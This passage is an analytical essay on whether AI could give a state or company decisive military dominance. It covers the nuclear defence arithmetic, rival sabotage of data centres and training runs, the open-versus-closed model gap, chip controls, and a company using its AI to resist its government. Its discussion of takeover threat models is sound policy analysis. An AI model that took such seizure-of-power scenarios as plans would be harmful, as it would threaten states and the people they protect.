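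Aschenbrenner believes the leader in AI could disable a rival's nuclear forces. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish more carefully between weapons that could do this and less decisive ones. An AI cyberweapon that wrecked a country's power grid would give the attacker a huge advantage, but a victim with working nuclear missiles could still strike back.

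Nuclear defence has to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, which leaves 15. If the leader's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 79%

To reduce the chance of even one of the 15 warheads getting through to 1%, the defences would need a 99.93% chance of stopping each one. The leader could never test the whole system in realistic conditions, and one undetected flaw might let all 15 through. Katzke and Futerman think the United States would not risk losing even one major city in a war it expected to win. If other governments are equally cautious, achieving a near-perfect defence is the hardest step in the dominance argument.

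### What rivals might do first

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to act before the leader completes its AI project. Rivals would begin by spying on the project. They might then secretly corrupt its training runs, the long computations that produce a model, or openly attack the cooling and power systems of its data centres. As a last resort, they could fire missiles at the data centres. The leader could put these underground, but building them would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still do damage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and believe it already discourages states from trying to dominate the world with AI.

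Their main precedent for secret sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. They also note that American leaders considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Americans did not act, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

A government that planned to sabotage a rival's AI would also have to decide when. Each new model is usually only somewhat better than the last, so there may be no obvious moment when the danger becomes intolerable. A government might wait too long, or attack a data centre that was only running a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states allow inspections and tell one another what would provoke an attack.

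Katzke and Futerman fear that such attacks would start a war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. In their view, a state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, it could hide its project, or its rivals thought they could still win. In the first case, the state would have little reason to race. Hiding a project that used so much electricity, construction and staff would be very hard. And rivals would expect to win only if the race was close, which would leave no time to make the technology safe.

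The leader may also lose its lead if spies can steal its research, but if they can't, its rivals have more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think that each state would prefer not to race if it believed the others would hold back too. In their illustration, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Write *p* for the chance that the other state holds back. A state does better by holding back when:

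10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%, so very little trust is enough. But if holding back together were worth only 3 points, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. The case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments think a race would be.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty unrealistic, because a state that broke it could get a decisive lead within months. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could verify compliance, since a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That seems doubtful, because the companies that sell chatbots also train the most advanced models, often with the same kinds of chips and data centers.

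### Why electricity took decades to change war

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, whereas the dominance argument likens it to the atomic bomb. AI and electricity are both general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and work best when other technologies and organisations change to suit them. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies affect armies slowly, through many small applications and through better factories at home.

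Engineers had practical electric generators by the 1870s, but American manufacturers did not get the full benefit until the 1920s because they first had to rearrange their factories so that each machine had its own motor. British warships began carrying radios in 1900, but the navy's worldwide radio network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because captains disliked taking orders from shore. Radar, which relied on a discovery made in 1888, did not become important until the Second World War.

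People in the early 1900s predicted the military effects of electricity badly. In 1911 an American magazine imagined that by 1950 armies would use waves of electricity to destroy everything for hundreds of miles. The naval officer Bradley Fiske, one of the best-informed Americans on military electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

Ding and Dafoe also compare Britain with Russia. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, during its war with Japan, but it had no leading electrical companies and imported vital parts. In 1914 the Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio, which helped them win at Tannenberg and capture 100,000 men. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, so general backwardness does not fully explain its trouble with electricity. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies favour armies that can draw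 on skilled workers and companies across a whole economy, so they are less confident than Horowitz that commercial AI will spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armies.

This is only one technology, and the outcome at Tannenberg had other causes. An army can also install software faster than it can rewire a fleet, and AI, unlike electric motors, can help design its successors. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that some AI systems can act on their own, which electricity could not. They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. Drones have already changed the war in Ukraine, but people still pilot most of them, and they are one application among many.

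### How far behind are the followers?

If AI is already speeding up its own development, the leaders should be pulling further ahead. The best available measure of their lead is the gap between closed models, which people can use only on the developer's terms, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. For hacking and other cyber tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*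 put the cyber gap at six to seven months.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6–10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

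The two organisations use different tests, so the last two rows do not show that the cyber gap grew again. None of the figures suggests that leaders are pulling away quickly, although the Anthropic presentation predicted that they would be by about now.

The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost half. A measured lag of four months might then be nearly eight. But testers often run open models through outside companies, which may lower the models' scores and exaggerate the gap.

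Open models also do worse on some of the hardest tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. One test measured how far a model could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged about 76%, and Kimi K3 was well behind. The Decoder suggests that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) may explain the gap. If so, some followers depend on using the leader's products, and would fall further behind if the leader stopped offering them.

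Access matters most for cyber tasks. AISI reports that the most capable cyber models it has tested have always been closed, so their developers can decide who uses them. A company could let its own government, or a few trusted customers, search for flaws in other people's software months before anyone else had an equally good model. Once an open model catches up, anyone who downloads it can use it for attacks, because its safeguards are easy to remove. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that the shrinking gap between closed and open models gives defenders less time to prepare.

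A lead of a few months looks short for conquest. Suppose a new fighter aircraft normally takes 20 years to develop and AI cuts this to two. If a follower had equal resources but was four months behind, the leader would have only those four months to win a war and secure the gains before the follower had its own aircraft. Cortés needed two years to take the Aztec capital, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. However, the lag between closed and open models is only a rough guide to the lag between states. A leader may have better models that it has not released, and a follower with an equally good model may have too few chips to run many copies of it.

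### Has AI begun to speed up its own progress?

AI has been improving very quickly, mostly because people have spent more money and found better methods. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen to about a third each year. Combined with further improvements after training, this is like having over 30 times as much computing every year. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Research might therefore accelerate once AI can replace researchers, but these figures don't show whether it has begun to.

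There is some direct evidence of AI improving AI, but only slightly. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had made one part of the training process for Google's Gemini models 23% faster. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

In another study from 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result is weak evidence of their effect now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including those of AI companies. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily speed up research, particularly if chips for experiments are scarce.

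The fairly steady gap between open and closed models suggests that self-improvement has not yet given the leaders a rapidly growing advantage. Leaders and followers could still be speeding up together.

### Are chips easier to control than saltpetre?

Medieval workers could find saltpetre for gunpowder in almost any stable, and bell-founders all over Europe could cast cannon. By contrast, very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and Taiwan is central to their production. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to guard these chips as they guard enriched uranium, because a model's performance is closely related to the amount of computing used to train it. A king could not disable a cannon he had sold, but they suggest that chips could report their location and stop working if they crossed the wrong border or lost their owner's authorisation.

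Control over chips may slow a rival without stopping it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that China's own AI chips cost two to three times as much as equivalent American designs for the same performance. At two and a half times, computing that cost the United States $100 billion would cost China $250 billion, which a large state could pay if it cared enough. He thought electricity would limit the largest future data centres more than chips would, and that China might have the advantage in supplying it. Over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

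Better methods also help countries that have fewer chips. If the computing needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, a country with one-ninth of the leader's computing could match the leader's present model in two years, though the leader would have a better one by then.

Models are also much easier to steal than fighter aircraft. Gilli and Gilli found that copying a fighter takes years of trial and error, even with stolen designs. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy who copies them has the finished product. The thief would still need chips and electricity to run it at scale, much as a lord with one good cannon still lacked the other guns, powder and transport needed for a siege. Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their most important methods.

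### What would an answer to AI look like?

Cheap measures might protect a country from superior AI, just as an earthen wall protected Pisa from siege guns. The country could, for example, disconnect power stations from the internet and fix software faster. Hendrycks and colleagues note that programs like Chrome, which developers update often, are hard to attack for long. But power and water systems can go years without fixes, and they think attackers have the advantage there. AI that finds flaws could also help defenders fix them, provided the defenders get it before attackers do.

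A nuclear power that feared losing its deterrent could build more missiles and decoys, or keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning of an attack. Keeping them ready would be quick and cheap, but it would make an accidental war more likely.

States could also attack the AI directly, by striking the data centres that run it. Like a castle, a data centre is large, expensive and unable to move, and satellites can find it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. A rival with no advanced AI might therefore be able to deprive the leader of its AI, if the rival was willing to risk retaliation.

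All these answers work only if the defender has time to prepare, as the Pisans did. If AI produced new kinds of attack every few months, defences against the previous kind might be useless by the time anyone finished building them.

### Could a company keep the lead for itself?

Private companies own many of the leading AI systems, so a company could reach superintelligence before any government did. But companies have found it hard to stay far ahead of one another. OpenAI seemed to have a large lead when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but Aschenbrenner writes that Google was a serious competitor a year and a half later. Researchers can change employers, as gunmakers did, and take their knowledge with them. A company that keeps its best models to itself also gives up revenue from customers, which it needs to buy chips.

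A company also depends on a state in ways that another state would not. Courts enforce its contracts and protect its property. Officials approve its data centres and their connections to the power grid. If a foreign government sends hackers or missiles, the company has no army to respond. The mercenary captain Falkes de Bréauté lost his castles once the English government turned against him. Anthropic likewise lost much of its military business when its government turned against it, though it kept its models and its other customers.

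The American government could go much further. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI as capable as people through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a programme to take control of the chip supply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry. A company with a decisive lead might resist if its AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, but it would first have to build that force without the state stopping it.

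The English East India Company began as a trading business under a royal charter and became a military power. It conquered much of India from the 1750s and had over 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century. It did this thousands of miles from London, in a region where the Mughal empire was breaking up, and often with the help of British troops and warships. Parliament began to supervise it in 1773. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the British government took over its territories and its army.
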